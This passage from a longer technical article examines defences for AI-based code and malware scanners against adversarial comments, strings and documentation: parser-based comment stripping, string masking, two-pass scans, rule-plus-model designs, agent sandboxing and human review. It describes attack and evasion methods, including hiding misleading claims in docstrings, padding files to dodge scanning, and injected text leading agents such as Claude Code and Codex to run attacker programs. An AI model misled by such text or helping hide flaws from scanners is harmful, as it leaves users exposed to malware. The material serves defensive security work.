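A scanner that withholds a pull request's description can also withhold comments, by passing each file through a parser that discards them and giving the model only the result. If this is done carefully, comments cannot affect the verdict, however cleverly an attacker writes them. Adversarial text elsewhere can still reach the model, and discarding comments can remove useful information.

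### From characters to a syntax tree

A source file is a long row of characters. Take the last line of `mean_wait`, the function from `visits.py`:

```python
return sum(minutes) / len(minutes)
```

The tokenizer groups these characters from left to right into ten tokens: `return`, `sum`, `(`, `minutes`, `)`, `/`, `len`, `(`, `minutes` and `)`. It also tracks where each string begins and ends, because a hash sign starts a comment only outside a string.

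The parser then applies the rules of Python's grammar to work out how the tokens fit together. The result is a syntax tree, shown here in simplified form:

```text
Return
  Divide
    Call sum
      minutes
    Call len
      minutes
```

The line returns the result of a division, and each side of the division is a function call. The tree has no brackets because its shape already shows what they enclosed.

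An abstract syntax tree keeps what determines the program's behaviour and usually omits comments and layout, while a concrete syntax tree keeps everything. The documentation of LibCST, a library for rewriting Python code, compares the two on a single function call followed by a comment. The abstract tree from Python's own `ast` module contains neither the comment nor the spacing between the arguments. LibCST's tree contains both, and a program can reproduce the original file from it exactly. So an operator who hears that a scanner "parses the code first" can't assume that comments never reach the model. A scanner that uses a concrete tree has to delete the comments in a separate step.

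### A function parsed and regenerated

A scanner can turn the tree back into ordinary code before giving it to the model. In Python this takes one line, `ast.unparse(ast.parse(source))`. For `mean_wait`, the result is:

```python
def mean_wait(minutes):
    """Return the average waiting time."""
    if not minutes:
        return 'no visits recorded'
    return sum(minutes) / len(minutes)
```

The comment about empty lists is gone, but the docstring, the string literal and all the names remain. The double quotes around "no visits recorded" have become single quotes because the tree stores the string's value but not its quotation marks. According to Python's documentation for the `ast` module, the new code would produce an equivalent tree, but its text may not match the original.

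An attacker can get past this kind of stripping by moving a false claim from a comment into a docstring. The parser can identify docstrings, so the scanner could delete them too, but this might remove evidence. A program can read its own docstrings while it runs, so a malware author could store part of a payload in one.

### Why text patterns damage code

It is tempting to skip the parser and delete comments with a text pattern, such as a rule that removes everything from a hash sign to the end of the line. That rule works on `mean_wait`, but not on this harmless line:

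```python
page = "visits.html#today"
```

The rule would leave `page = "visits.html`, which is not valid Python. JavaScript comments can start with two slashes, which also appear in most full web addresses. A similar rule could therefore delete the address where a malicious package sends stolen passwords.

Patterns for block comments can do more damage. If one string contains the mark that opens a comment and a later string contains the mark that closes it, the pattern may delete all the working code between them. An attacker could arrange this. A proper tokenizer avoids these mistakes because it tracks which characters belong to strings.

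### Keeping the original line numbers

The division is on line 5 of the regenerated function but on line 6 of the original. If the model reports a flaw on line 5, a programmer who opens the original file will look at the wrong statement.

One solution is to replace each comment-only line with a blank line. This preserves the line numbering but also reveals how many such lines there were. That is very little information, but two versions of a file that differ only in their number of comment lines would no longer give the model identical input.

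A stricter solution uses the syntax tree, where Python's parser records the original line and column of each statement and expression. The scanner can save these positions in a table that the model never receives, let the model refer to lines in the regenerated code, and then convert those line numbers back to the original ones.

### What stripping guarantees

Let A and B be two files, and let S(A) and S(B) be the results of stripping them. If S(A) = S(B), and the scanner receives only the stripped file, then for every possible verdict *v*:

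P(*v* | A) = P(*v* | B)

The statement is about probabilities because a model may give different answers to the same input. Scans of A and B can still differ by chance, but not because their comments differ.

This guarantee doesn't depend on how good the model is or how many times an attacker revises a comment. Even the adaptive comments in Wu and Nita-Rotaru's experiment could not have affected a detector that received only stripped code.

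Wu and Nita-Rotaru didn't test stripping all comments because, they argue, comments improve vulnerability detection. They cite two systems, SCALE and VulTrLM. According to *Towards Behavior Tree-Guided Vulnerability Detection with Lightweight LLMs* (2026), SCALE attaches short, automatically generated comments to a syntax tree, and VulTrLM also adds comments to parts of the tree. This is a reason to add explanations to the code, but a scanner could generate them after stripping the original comments, so it isn't a strong reason to keep an untrusted author's comments.

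The condition that the scanner receives only the stripped file is easy to break. If a scanner skips files over 1 MB and checks the size before stripping, an attacker could add a huge comment to keep a file from being scanned. An agent that opens the original files also breaks it. The guarantee also requires stripping to succeed on both files, but stripping may fail if one has a comment so long that the parser times out.

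Even when the guarantee holds, the verdict can be wrong. The scanner will simply make the same mistake whatever the comments contain.

### What still reaches the model

Stripping comments would have removed the adversarial text from several of the real malware samples described earlier, including FRUITSHELL and GuardBreaker. Schneier explains that in the Hades worm, the malicious code began after the block comment, with a command to decode and run a large array of character codes. Stripping the comment would have put that command at the top of the file the model received.

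Removing comments with a parser would not have helped with `eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2`, where the adversarial text was in a string. It also would not have removed the instructions that Hades planted in the settings files of coding assistants, because a parser for JavaScript or Python doesn't process those files. README files, commit messages and pull-request descriptions need to be handled separately too.

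Removing comments also leaves names in place, and they can mislead a model as easily as a comment can. An attacker can name a function `check_permissions` even if it checks nothing. Attackers can also arrange the code so that a model overlooks the harmful part, and removing comments doesn't prevent this.

Stripping comments shortens a file that an attacker has padded with them, but the attacker could pad it with harmless functions instead. Stripping also would not have much shortened many of the largest scripts in Cloudflare's experiment, which were mostly library code.

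### The costs of parsing first

The most obvious drawback is that the model loses honest explanations, such as the comment in `mean_wait` about empty lists. The models in Rahman, Sakib and colleagues' experiment made good use of the original comments.

Some comments are instructions to other tools. Python type checkers, which look for mismatched kinds of data, skip errors on lines marked `# type: ignore`, and Bandit, a rule-based security scanner, skips lines marked `# nosec`. A reviewer may want to know that someone has switched off a warning, especially beside a dangerous operation. Python's parser can record where the `type: ignore` comments are, so a scanner that removes comments could restore the bare instruction without any text an attacker had added to it.

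In a few cases, deleting a comment deletes code that runs. A Go program can include C code written in a comment directly above a special import line, and Go's tools compile that code into the program. A general-purpose comment stripper would remove it before the model reads the file, so each language needs its own list of exceptions.

Parsing can also fail. The file may have a syntax error or use an older version of the language, and Python's documentation warns that a large or complex enough input can crash the interpreter. The scanner should therefore run its parser in a separate process with limits on time and memory. If parsing fails and the scanner sends the original file instead, the comments reach the model, and an attacker may be able to cause this failure deliberately. It is safer to record that stripping failed and treat any clean result from the original file as provisional.

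The scanner's parser may interpret code differently from the program that will run it. A parser that follows the rules of Python 3.9 rejects `match` statements, which Python 3.10 introduced. The `ast` module can imitate older versions, but its documentation describes this as "best-effort". The module also accepts some code that Python can't run, such as a `return` statement outside any function. Rejecting a valid file causes a delay, but a parser that mistook working code for a comment would hide the code from the model. The best protection is to use the same parser, in the same version, as the computer that will run the program. This is often impossible for a public package because its users have many different versions.

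A string can contain a whole program. The parser treats the string as a single value, so stripping comments from the outer code leaves any comments inside the string intact. If the scanner decodes the string, it also has to parse the result and strip its comments, and repeat this for any program nested inside.

### Deleting, masking or labelling strings

A scanner can treat string literals more strictly than Python's parser does. It can delete their contents, replace them with a neutral description, or keep them and label them as untrusted data. The best choice depends on what the string is for.

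Suppose one file contains the line `password = "winter-garden-42"`, which is a vulnerability because anyone who can read the code learns the password. Another file decodes a 48,000-character string and runs the result, which could be malware.

| Treatment | Hard-coded password | Encoded payload | Adversarial text in a string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the contents | Looks like an empty password | The program seems to run nothing | Removed |
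| Mask with "16 characters" or "48,000 characters" | Visible as a fixed value, but it might be a harmless placeholder | The model can tell that the program runs something hidden, but not what | Removed |
| Label as untrusted data | Fully visible | Fully visible, but may fill the context window | Still reaches the model |

Deleting the contents hurts detection most, because it makes both programs look safer than they are. A mask at least shows that something is there, and it can include facts that an ordinary program has worked out, such as whether the string is in Base64, a common way of writing data as text. Labelling preserves all the evidence but relies on the model to ignore instructions in the labelled text.

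*CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) describes a JavaScript preprocessor developed at Socket and the University of Wisconsin–Madison. It removes comments, repeatedly decodes hidden strings, separates bundled libraries, discards code that seems unrelated to any dangerous operation, and shortens long strings and names. A shortened string keeps its beginning and end, with a note of how many characters were removed. Long web addresses keep their first 48 and last 8 characters, because the site's name is often important evidence.

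Shortening strings can make malicious code easier or harder to detect. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues describe a package called `regve` that ran a payload that was compressed as well as encoded, so the preprocessor couldn't decode it and shortened it instead. DeepSeek V4 Flash's maliciousness score for the package then rose from 0.3 to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shortening hid what the payload did but left the suspicious code that unpacked and ran it. They also warn that an attacker could put harmful code in the middle of a long string, where shortening would remove it and leave harmless text at both ends.

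A scanner also cannot flag every encoded program as malicious. The harmless package `@kittycad/lib` contains one, and a model called the package malicious solely because of it. Decoding is better than masking when it works, because the model can then assess what the hidden program does. In one malicious package, DeepSeek V4 Flash initially mistook the code for a legitimate Google Ads library. After the preprocessor decoded the strings, the model identified a function that sent licence keys and system information to an outside address.

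Shortening long strings isn't a complete defence against adversarial text, because a one-sentence claim that a package is safe may fit under the length limit. A stricter scanner could mask every string the program never uses. This would have hidden the adversarial string in `eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2`, but an attacker could get around it by having the program print the string.

Comment stripping also prevents attackers from using comments to forge the markers in the extracted code. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues add their own comments to mark where each extracted piece begins, after the preprocessor has deleted all the original ones.

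### Renaming variables

Cloudflare recommends replacing names with neutral ones such as `variable1`, so that a reassuring name can't influence the model. In `mean_wait`, the scanner could rename the function and `minutes`, but would have to keep `sum` and `len`, which are built into Python. Names from outside libraries also have to stay, because the model needs them to distinguish a function that sends data from one that prints it.

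Renaming has the same drawback as comment stripping, because accurate names help explain a program. If a variable called `password` becomes `variable7`, a hard-coded value assigned to it no longer looks like a password. Some flaws, such as checking the wrong user's permissions, may be obvious only from the variables' names.

Noirot Ferrand and colleagues rename only very long identifiers, mainly to save space. This keeps most accurate names but also most misleading ones, such as `validateLicense` for the function that sent out the licence keys. Cloudflare didn't test renaming, so its effect on detection is unknown.

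### Results from the JavaScript preprocessor

Noirot Ferrand and colleagues tested their preprocessor on 4,884 files from npm packages, half of them malicious. They concentrated on the 512 files longer than 25,000 tokens, of which 166 were malicious. Without preprocessing, most of the scanners they tried could process only about 70% of these large files. They counted any file a scanner couldn't process as benign, as a scanner that fails open would.

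Preprocessing raised this coverage to between 98.8% and 100% when the scanner sent only the three most suspicious pieces of any file that was still too long. With DeepSeek V4 Flash and a single prompt, the miss rate fell from 34.3% to 15.7%. Preprocessing a typical large file took about 30 seconds, but the savings from shorter inputs outweighed the extra computing.

The results were worse for smaller files. When GPT-5.6 Luna analysed the code in several stages, the preprocessor raised its miss rate on all 4,884 files from 9.5% to 13.1%, even though the rate fell on the large ones. Subtracting the large files gives a rise from about 8% to almost 13% on the rest. Some other combinations of model and method improved slightly, but Noirot Ferrand and colleagues recommend the preprocessor mainly for large files.

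Removing comments was never tested by itself, so its share of either effect is unknown. Decoding could also have caused some of the new misses, for example by removing signs of concealment that had led a model to flag the code.

### Did stripping help or hurt?

Thornton did test comment stripping by itself, on four of the commercial models from the experiment with 100 vulnerable programs. Thornton also tested a two-pass scan, in which the model examines the code once with comments and once without, and the scanner reports every flaw found in either pass. These are the detection rates:

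| Model | Misleading comments, no defence | Comments stripped | Two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0% | 96.9% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.9% | 95.9% | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 93.0% | 89.0% | 94.5% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 92.0% | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| Average | 92.7% | 93.2% | 96.1% |

Stripping comments improved the results of two of the four models and raised the average slightly. Thornton still concludes that it hurts and advises against it, mainly because DeepSeek Chat lost four points. Thornton explains the drop by saying that stripping removes context that weaker models depend on. But the comments in this test were written to mislead, so any help they gave was accidental. They might have drawn attention to a flaw by denying it, or supplied a word that the keyword scoring counted as a detection.

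DeepSeek's loss is also weak evidence in itself. Stripping the comments from these programs should restore the bare code, and in the main experiment chance could easily explain the same gap between DeepSeek's results on bare and commented code.

The gains for Claude Opus and GPT-5.2 are no more reliable, because the columns seem to cover different sets of cases. Thornton ran 4,646 evaluations of four defences on four models, or about 290 for each combination, but there were only 100 programs. Thornton probably pooled several commented versions of each program. Two versions of all 100 programs and three more of the first 30 would make exactly 290. The first 30 programs, which were easier than the rest, would then count for more in the defence columns. Weighted this way, the models' earlier results on bare code would be 96.6% for Opus and 95.2% for GPT-5.2, close to their scores with stripping.

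Another defence that Thornton tested confirms the mismatch. It searched comments for about 30 suspicious patterns and warned the model about any it found. According to Thornton, it recovered none of the flaws that the undefended models had missed, but that can't be true of the cases on which Opus scored 96.9% with the defence and 94.0% without it.

Thornton's results therefore don't establish that stripping comments makes much difference either way. Cloudflare gives the opposite advice, calling comment removal "trivial but highly effective", but didn't test it as a defence. Its results suggest the benefit would vary by model. Stripping would have protected non-frontier model 1, which missed many more scripts when they contained reassuring comments. But non-frontier model 2 would have lost an advantage, since large numbers of comments made it more suspicious.

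A scanner can recover some of that advantage by having an ordinary program search the deleted comments for text addressed to AI reviewers and hold any file that contains it.

The case for stripping comments is stronger when a scanner checks a stranger's package for malware than when a company checks its own code for accidental flaws, where honest comments are more useful. No experiment has yet measured well how useful they are. Thornton's programs included versions with accurate comments, but those comments explicitly described the vulnerability, which real programmers rarely do.

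A scanner could also remove only the comments whose claims can't be verified from the code. Wu and Nita-Rotaru found that this kept evasion below 3%, while warnings in the prompt gave uneven protection. However, their filter was itself a model, and they tested it only on comments written to fool the detectors, not the filter.

### Scanning with and without comments

The two-pass scan did better than stripping for all four of Thornton's models. It keeps the benefit of honest comments and still limits what a dishonest one can do. If F₁ is the set of flaws found without comments and F₂ the set found with them, the scanner reports the union of the two:

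F₁ ∪ F₂ ⊇ F₁

A comment can affect only F₂, so it can add findings to the report but can't remove any that the model made on the stripped code. This also protects against refusals, as long as the scanner keeps the first pass's results when adversarial text stops the second pass.

Part of the improvement may come from scanning twice, because a model that misses a flaw in one pass may find it in the next even if the comments make no difference. Thornton could have checked this by scanning the same commented code twice and combining the findings. Combining two passes also combines their false alarms, which Thornton's experiment couldn't measure. Two passes cost about twice as much as one, so Thornton recommends them only for critical code, such as programs that handle passwords or payments.

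Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested a different two-pass arrangement against adaptive comments. The detector first analysed the stripped code, then received that analysis together with the commented code and gave a final verdict. It was supposed to change its first answer only if it found a genuine mistake. These are the shares of previously detected flaws that an attacker could hide:

| Detector | No defence | Stripped first pass |
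|---|---|---|
| VulnLLM-R | 91.2% | 0.0% |
| Vul-RAG | 95.5% | 49.5% |
| OpenVul | 97.4% | 49.6% |
| VulTrial | 100.0% | 96.2% |

The arrangement fully protected VulnLLM-R but barely protected VulTrial. VulTrial runs a debate between several models on each suspected flaw, and the false comment could lead the later ones to reject the first analysis. Vul-RAG compares code with records of past vulnerabilities. It searched for new records after the first pass, and these could also overturn the original finding.

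To prevent this, a scanner can apply the rule suggested earlier for pull-request descriptions and let the second pass dismiss a finding only if it cites code that makes the program safe. Something other than the comment would then have to confirm that the cited code does this.

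## How deployed scanners combine fixed rules, models and agents

Fixed rules can provide some of that independent confirmation, because a false claim in a comment doesn't affect them. Several companies now offer scanners that combine rules, models and agents. How much a misled model can hide depends largely on whether it adds to the rules' findings or filters them.

### Four current systems

GitHub, a website where programmers store and review code, has two scanners for pull requests. CodeQL applies fixed rules by converting code into a database and running queries on it, such as a search for any path from a visitor's input to a database command. AI Scan uses a language model. GitHub's *Code scanning shows AI security detections on pull requests* (2026) announced a preview in July that required CodeQL and a Copilot licence, but AI Scan now requires neither, according to GitHub's current guide,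 *AI Scan for pull requests*.

Datadog, which handles nearly 10,000 pull requests a week, runs a scanner called BewAIre alongside its rule-based tools. Lamb and colleagues report that early versions wrongly flagged over 10% of harmless changes, which at that volume would mean about 1,000 false alarms a week. Six months later the rate was below 0.03%, or about three a week. Part of the improvement came from telling the model to pass patterns that staff considered safe, such as demo environments. An attacker who learned of such an exception could imitate the pattern.

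Anthropic offers Claude Security as a managed service and as a plugin for Claude Code. In the plugin, some agents map the code and look for flaws, while others check each finding before it goes into the report. OpenAI's Codex Security also uses an agent. According to OpenAI's *Codex Security*, the agent first builds a threat model (a description of who might attack the program and how), then looks for flaws and tries to reproduce them in an isolated environment before reporting them.

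| System | What the model reads | Parsing or comment removal | After a refusal | Power over rule-based alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub AI Scan | The pull request's code and search results from the repository | Not documented | Not documented | None documented |
| Datadog BewAIre | The diff and details such as the author | Splits the diff as plain text | Not described | None described |
| Claude Security plugin | The repository or a set of changes, including documentation | Not documented | Another model usually retries | Can list them as "Not validated" |
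| Codex Security | The repository or a set of changes, including comments | Comments stay in | The scan may stop early | Can mark them "not_actionable" |

### What reaches the models

None of the four companies describes removing comments before its model reads the code. OpenAI keeps them deliberately. It says in *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026) that its model reads comments but doesn't necessarily believe them, and that a comment denying a real bug "does not confuse it". This claim fits what Thornton and Cloudflare found for most models, but OpenAI gives no test results to support it.

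Datadog's security testers tried to fool BewAIre with prompt injection and other deceptive text, and the company used the results to improve it. Lamb and colleagues don't report how often the testers succeeded. In one example they give, BewAIre analysed a malicious commit to tj-actions, a popular automation tool, and listed the misleading commit message among its reasons for suspicion.

Documentation can also influence a verdict. The Claude Security plugin considers what a project's README and SECURITY.md files claim about trusted users and intended behaviour. Anthropic advises owners to keep these files up to date, and warns that a wrong statement in any notes they supply can hide a vulnerability. The main danger for a company scanning its own code is probably an outdated file, but in a stranger's project, the attacker may have written the documentation. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude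 Security*, customers may use the managed service only on code they own, so it isn't meant for checking public packages.

GitHub limits the untrusted text that reaches AI Scan. AI Scan doesn't follow the instruction files that projects keep for coding assistants, a kind of file that the Hades worm planted. It also skips pull requests from forks, the separate copies of a project in which outsiders usually work. Skipping these pull requests keeps many outsiders' text away from the model, but their code gets no AI scan. GitHub doesn't document whether the model receives the title and description of the pull requests it scans.

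AI Scan and Anthropic's scanning job for GitHub also skip pull requests from Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating a project's outside packages. These changes often contain little more than a new version number, so scanning them would reveal little, but the new version may contain malware. Anthropic's job marks the skipped pull requests as passed, so a passed check on one doesn't mean that any model has read the package.

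### After a refusal

Anthropic gives the most detail about refusals. When a safety filter flags a request from the plugin, Claude Code normally sends it to an Opus model. Customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft may get a refusal message instead, depending on their settings. If the filters stop one of the scan's agents altogether, the user has to start a new scan. The scan report lists which parts of the code the scan did and didn't examine.

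OpenAI warns that its API safeguards may occasionally flag legitimate defensive work and temporarily limit access to a model. Codex has separate safeguards. A third-party guide, Aident's *Codex Security Says "This Content Can't Be Shown"?*, reports that these can interrupt a security scan, and that the command-line version returns exit code 2 after an error or an incomplete scan. Build systems normally treat any nonzero exit code as a failure, so a required check would fail closed unless the operator had chosen to ignore the code.

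GitHub doesn't explain what AI Scan does when its model refuses. AI Scan's findings can't block a merge, so code could be merged after a refusal, just as it could after a scan with no findings. AI Scan also produces no findings once the customer's budget runs out. Lamb and colleagues don't discuss refusals either. Their account of BewAIre starts with pull requests that programmers have already merged, so a missing verdict would presumably leave that code in place.

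### Adding findings and filtering them

When a model adds findings, the scanner reports anything that either the model or the rules flag. When a model filters findings, it checks the rules' alerts and dismisses those it classifies as false positives, and the same model can be much more dangerous in this role.

Suppose the rules miss 30% of flaws, the model misses 10%, and their misses are independent. When the model adds findings, the scanner misses only the flaws that both miss:

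0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03, or 3%

When the model filters, the scanner reports a flaw only if the rules flag it and the model agrees:

1 − (0.70 × 0.90) = 0.37, or 37%

Now suppose adversarial text raises the model's miss rate to 50%. The scanner then misses 15% of flaws if the model adds findings and 65% if it filters them. The last column shows what would happen if the text misled the model every time:

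| Design | Miss rate, no attack | Miss rate, model misses 50% | Miss rate, model misses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Model alone | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| Model adds findings | 3% | 15% | 30% |
| Model filters findings | 37% | 65% | 100% |

Adding a model can't make the miss rate worse than that of the rules alone, and filtering can't make it better.

Companies filter anyway because rules produce many false alarms. Suppose the rules wrongly flag 20% of harmless functions and the model wrongly flags 10%, again independently. Adding, which reports anything either one flags, gives false alarms on 28% of harmless functions, while filtering, which reports only what both flag, gives them on 2%. Thornton cites SAST-Genius, a system that used a model to remove 91% of the false alarms from static analysis. Such a reduction may justify some extra misses in a company's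 own code, but those misses are harder to justify in code that an attacker may have written.

BewAIre adds to the findings of Datadog's rule-based tools. GitHub's pair of scanners doesn't fit either design, because AI Scan uses a model to cover only languages and frameworks that CodeQL doesn't, such as PHP and shell scripts. Of the two, only AI Scan can find flaws in a PHP file. If adversarial text raised its miss rate to 50%, the combined miss rate for that file would also be 50%, not 15%. People can dismiss CodeQL alerts by choosing a reason, but GitHub doesn't describe any way for AI Scan to dismiss them.

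OpenAI and Anthropic both offer a filter for alerts from other scanners. In OpenAI's *Triage a backlog*, Codex treats each alert as an unproven claim and returns one of three verdicts: confirmed, not actionable or needs review. It should call an alert not actionable only with evidence from the repository, such as an effective check or code that no attacker can reach. It also reads SECURITY.md to learn which inputs the project trusts, so a false statement there could affect the verdict. Codex keeps a result for every alert and doesn't close the original ticket on its own.

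Anthropic's version puts rejected alerts in a list headed "Not validated". Anthropic advises users to check that list themselves, because the model is more likely to reject a real flaw if the original alert was short, and many rule-based tools produce short alerts. Both companies have made filtering reversible, but the miss rates in the table still apply if nobody reviews the rejected alerts.

Claude Security also filters its findings, since its verifying agents can reject what its searching agents found. If the searching agents missed 10% of flaws and the verifiers wrongly rejected 10% of the rest, the scan would miss 19%. If adversarial text raised both rates to 50%, it would miss 75%. Codex Security's attempt to reproduce a flaw is harder to mislead with a comment, because the result depends on what the program does when it runs. But some real flaws are hard to reproduce, and OpenAI's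 overview doesn't cover what happens to those.

GitHub also uses rules to check a model. Its Copilot Autofix suggests repairs for CodeQL alerts, and a programmer has to accept each repair. GitHub gives the model short extracts of the relevant code and about the first ten lines of each file involved, which is where several malware authors put their adversarial text. A newer agent, announced in GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026), reruns the original analysis on its repair before opening a pull request. For a CodeQL alert, adversarial text can't influence that check. The alert might still disappear because the new code hides the flaw from CodeQL, so a programmer should confirm that the repair works.

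### When rules and models miss the same flaws

These calculations assumed that the rules and the model make independent mistakes. In practice their mistakes are probably correlated, because a flaw that involves several files or an unusual sequence of steps is hard for both. If J is the share of flaws that both miss, adding misses J, and filtering misses 0.30 + 0.10 − J.

If the rules and the model make mistakes independently, J is 3%. If the rules also miss everything that the model misses, J rises to 10%, and adding misses more than three times as many flaws. Filtering's miss rate falls from 37% to 30%, because the model no longer rejects any correct alerts. If adversarial text raises the model's miss rate to 50%, J could be as high as 30%. At that level, the model would find nothing that the rules had missed, so adding it would not help.

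An attacker can create this overlap on purpose. They can run a free tool such as Bandit on their own code and keep changing a planted flaw until the tool reports nothing. Only the model can then catch the flaw, so the attacker can concentrate on misleading the model. A low miss rate on accidental flaws is therefore weak evidence that a scanner will catch flaws planted this way.

Different models can miss the same flaw. One of Thornton's programs leaked a secret through the time it took to run, and four of the five commercial models missed this even when the code had no comments. If the models' mistakes were independent, their individual miss rates would imply only about a 1% chance of finding a program that at least four of them missed. Agents that check one another's work may therefore miss the same flaws, especially when they all use the same model.

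### Static-analysis findings as model input

A scanner can also put the rules' alerts into the model's prompt. Thornton tested this on four commercial models, using the vulnerable programs with misleading comments. The prompt included the alert, its line number and an instruction to verify whether the flaw was real. The average detection rate was 96.9%, the highest of the four defences tested, and the models caught the flaw in 27 of 57 cases they had missed earlier (47%). The two-pass scan came close but cost more.

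The choice of programs strongly favours this defence. Static analysis could detect all 100 flaws, so there was always a correct alert to give the model. A scanner that reported every alert should have missed none of these flaws. On these programs, the model could improve only the false-alarm rate, which Thornton didn't measure. In a real project, the rules would miss many flaws, and the model would get no alert for those.

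The recovery figure is also uncertain because the four models' detection rates with misleading comments imply about 27 misses, not 57, and Thornton doesn't explain the difference.

Most of the improvement came from DeepSeek Chat, which detected 96.6% of the flaws when it had the alerts. Its detection rate on code without comments was about 91%, assuming the easier programs count as heavily as they seem to in the defence tests. By the same comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 gained less than one percentage point. Alerts may therefore be most useful to operators who want to use a cheaper model.

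OpenAI chose not to give Codex Security a list of alerts at the start, arguing that the list would draw the agent back to places another tool had already examined. An alert can also contain a mistaken assumption about which safety checks work. OpenAI gives the example of a website that checks an address against an approved list, then decodes it and sends the visitor there. A rule can establish that the check took place, but usually not whether the decoded address is still safe. Liu and Gao's experiment supports the concern about mistaken assumptions, since false notes presented as a tool's output misled several models.

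OpenAI adds that it couldn't tell which flaws the agent had found by itself if the agent began with alerts. Thornton's 96.9% has this problem. But Thornton tested flaws that rules can detect, and OpenAI was mainly concerned with ones they can't, so each approach may suit its purpose. A scanner could combine the two by having the model search without the alerts first and then examine any alerts that its own findings don't cover, though Thornton didn't test that order.

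### Agents that can run commands

Adversarial text could also lead an agent that can run commands to damage the computer it is working on. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code written by an agent can use any files, credentials and network connections available in its environment. The 2026 "Friendly Fire" demonstration by the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, showed that adversarial text in an outside library could lead Claude Code and Codex to run an attacker's program during a security review.

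AI Now contacted both companies, although it considers the attack outside the scope of their disclosure policies. In its guide to the Claude Security plugin, Anthropic warns of the general risk that anyone who can add text or code to a pull request's branch can steer the plugin's GitHub job and make it run that code. Anthropic therefore recommends the job only for repositories whose owners trust everyone with permission to add code. By default, the job fails on pull requests from forks.

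Isolation limits what a misled agent can reach. OpenAI recommends running agents in virtual machines (simulated computers separate from the real one) and allowing connections only to approved addresses. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex has no network access by default, and on a user's own computer a sandbox typically confines it to the current project. Each Claude Code session in Anthropic's cloud runs in a separate virtual machine with limited network access. The sandbox for the Claude Security plugin's shell command works only on Linux. On Windows, users have to turn it off, and the scan then runs with the user's full access.

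Sandboxes can also have flaws. AI Now cites two in Claude Code's sandbox that became public in 2026, although its own demonstration didn't try to escape a sandbox. Operators therefore need to consider both what an attacker would find inside the sandbox and how hard it is to escape.

Read-only access reduces the risk further. When Codex sorts existing alerts, it inspects the code without running it. The software around the agent should enforce such limits, because adversarial text might lead the agent to ignore its prompt. In its instructions for automated scans, OpenAI gives Codex a sandbox with write access so it can create temporary files, and uses the prompt to tell it not to change the source code. If the operating system locked the source folder, the agent couldn't change the code there even if adversarial text misled it.

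A read-only agent could still leak a password if it could read the password and connect to the internet. It is safest to keep credentials out of the agent's environment. In OpenAI's instructions, the operator installs the software without the API key, then supplies the key only to the scanning process. Anthropic recommends creating a credential for the GitHub job alone, because a misled scan could use the credential to send model requests at the owner's expense. An operator can cancel a separate credential without interrupting other work.

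Some scans need to run code, because running a program can settle questions that reading it can't. OpenAI's Codex first sorts the alerts by reading alone, and the user can then start a validation step that may build and run the program. OpenAI tells users to review the proposed commands before approving them. An operator could carry out that step on a machine with no credentials and delete the machine afterwards.

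Approving every command by hand is slow, so both companies offer modes in which an AI system approves many of them. Anthropic says the Claude Security plugin works best in such a mode. AI Now's demonstration succeeded in these modes, so automatic approval can't replace isolation.

AI Now recommends keeping untrusted data away from any agent that can run arbitrary code or whose output informs security-critical decisions. The restriction on security decisions would rule out nearly every scanner described here. The restriction on running code is easier to justify, since an attacker-controlled program can do far more damage than a wrong verdict. AI Now also doubts that human approval would help much, because people who approve many commands tend to stop reading them carefully.

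## What human reviewers can and cannot add

Many companies leave the final decision to a person, hoping they will notice whatever misled the model. How much this helps depends on which code that person sees.

### Four tasks for a person

A human reviewer may check a flaw the scanner reported, decide a case the scanner left unresolved, inspect a sample of the code the scanner passed, or approve a change before it is merged into the project.

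| Task | Code the person sees | Failure it can catch | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a reported flaw | Only what the scanner flagged | False alarm | False "clean" verdict |
| Resolve a refusal or disagreement | Only unsettled cases | Missing or contradictory verdict | False "clean" verdict that nothing contradicted |
| Sample passed code | A selection of what passed | False "clean" verdict inside the sample | Everything outside the sample |
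| Approve a merge | Every change | Potentially any of these | Whatever the person doesn't notice |

A reviewer who sees only flagged code can't correct a false "clean" verdict. The reviewer can also lower the detection rate by dismissing real alerts, as can a model that filters alerts. If a scanner flags 90% of malicious changes and the reviewer confirms 80% of those, together they stop only 72%.

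Having a person review the code that the scanner refuses to assess protects a project only if the scanner fails closed, blocking that code until the review is done. Having a person approve every merge covers all the code, but that person has to find problems without an alert. This may be harder than it used to be. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of developers with different amounts of experience with AI assistants, found that developers seem to be shifting their thinking about security from when they write code to when they review it. If so, reviewers can rely less on the author having already considered security.

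### Reviewing with a model's advice

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how a model's advice affects reviewers. They planted 48 problems, from duplicated code to logic errors, in 12 small Java and Python programs and recruited 29 developers, all but one of them working professionals. They compared 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions. In the first, the developers had no earlier review to work from. In the second, they started from a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4). In the third, they started from a review that listed every planted problem, which the researchers had written themselves but described to the developers as automatic.

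| Result | No advice | ChatGPT's review | Review listing every planted problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems found, median | 50% | 50% | Usually 100% |
| Problems reported per review, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% of the planted problems on average, so the developers who received them added few of their own. These developers kept about seven of ChatGPT's nine comments per program. Two outside developers rated most of the extra problems they reported as less serious than the planted ones.

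The bottom row of the table matters most for adversarial text. Developers who had ChatGPT's review concentrated on the lines it mentioned, while those without it looked in more varied places. So if a comment stops a model from reporting a flaw, the model's other findings may also draw the reviewer's attention away from that flaw.

The advice saved no time, even when it was perfect, because the developers still had to check each comment against the code. It didn't make them more confident either.

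The equal medians are weaker evidence than they appear, because under the paper's own statistical model, ChatGPT's review could plausibly have halved the odds of finding a planted problem, doubled them, or had any effect in between. GPT-4 was also much weaker than current models, and most of the planted problems were unrelated to security. The experiment did not test how developers respond to a false report that code is clean.

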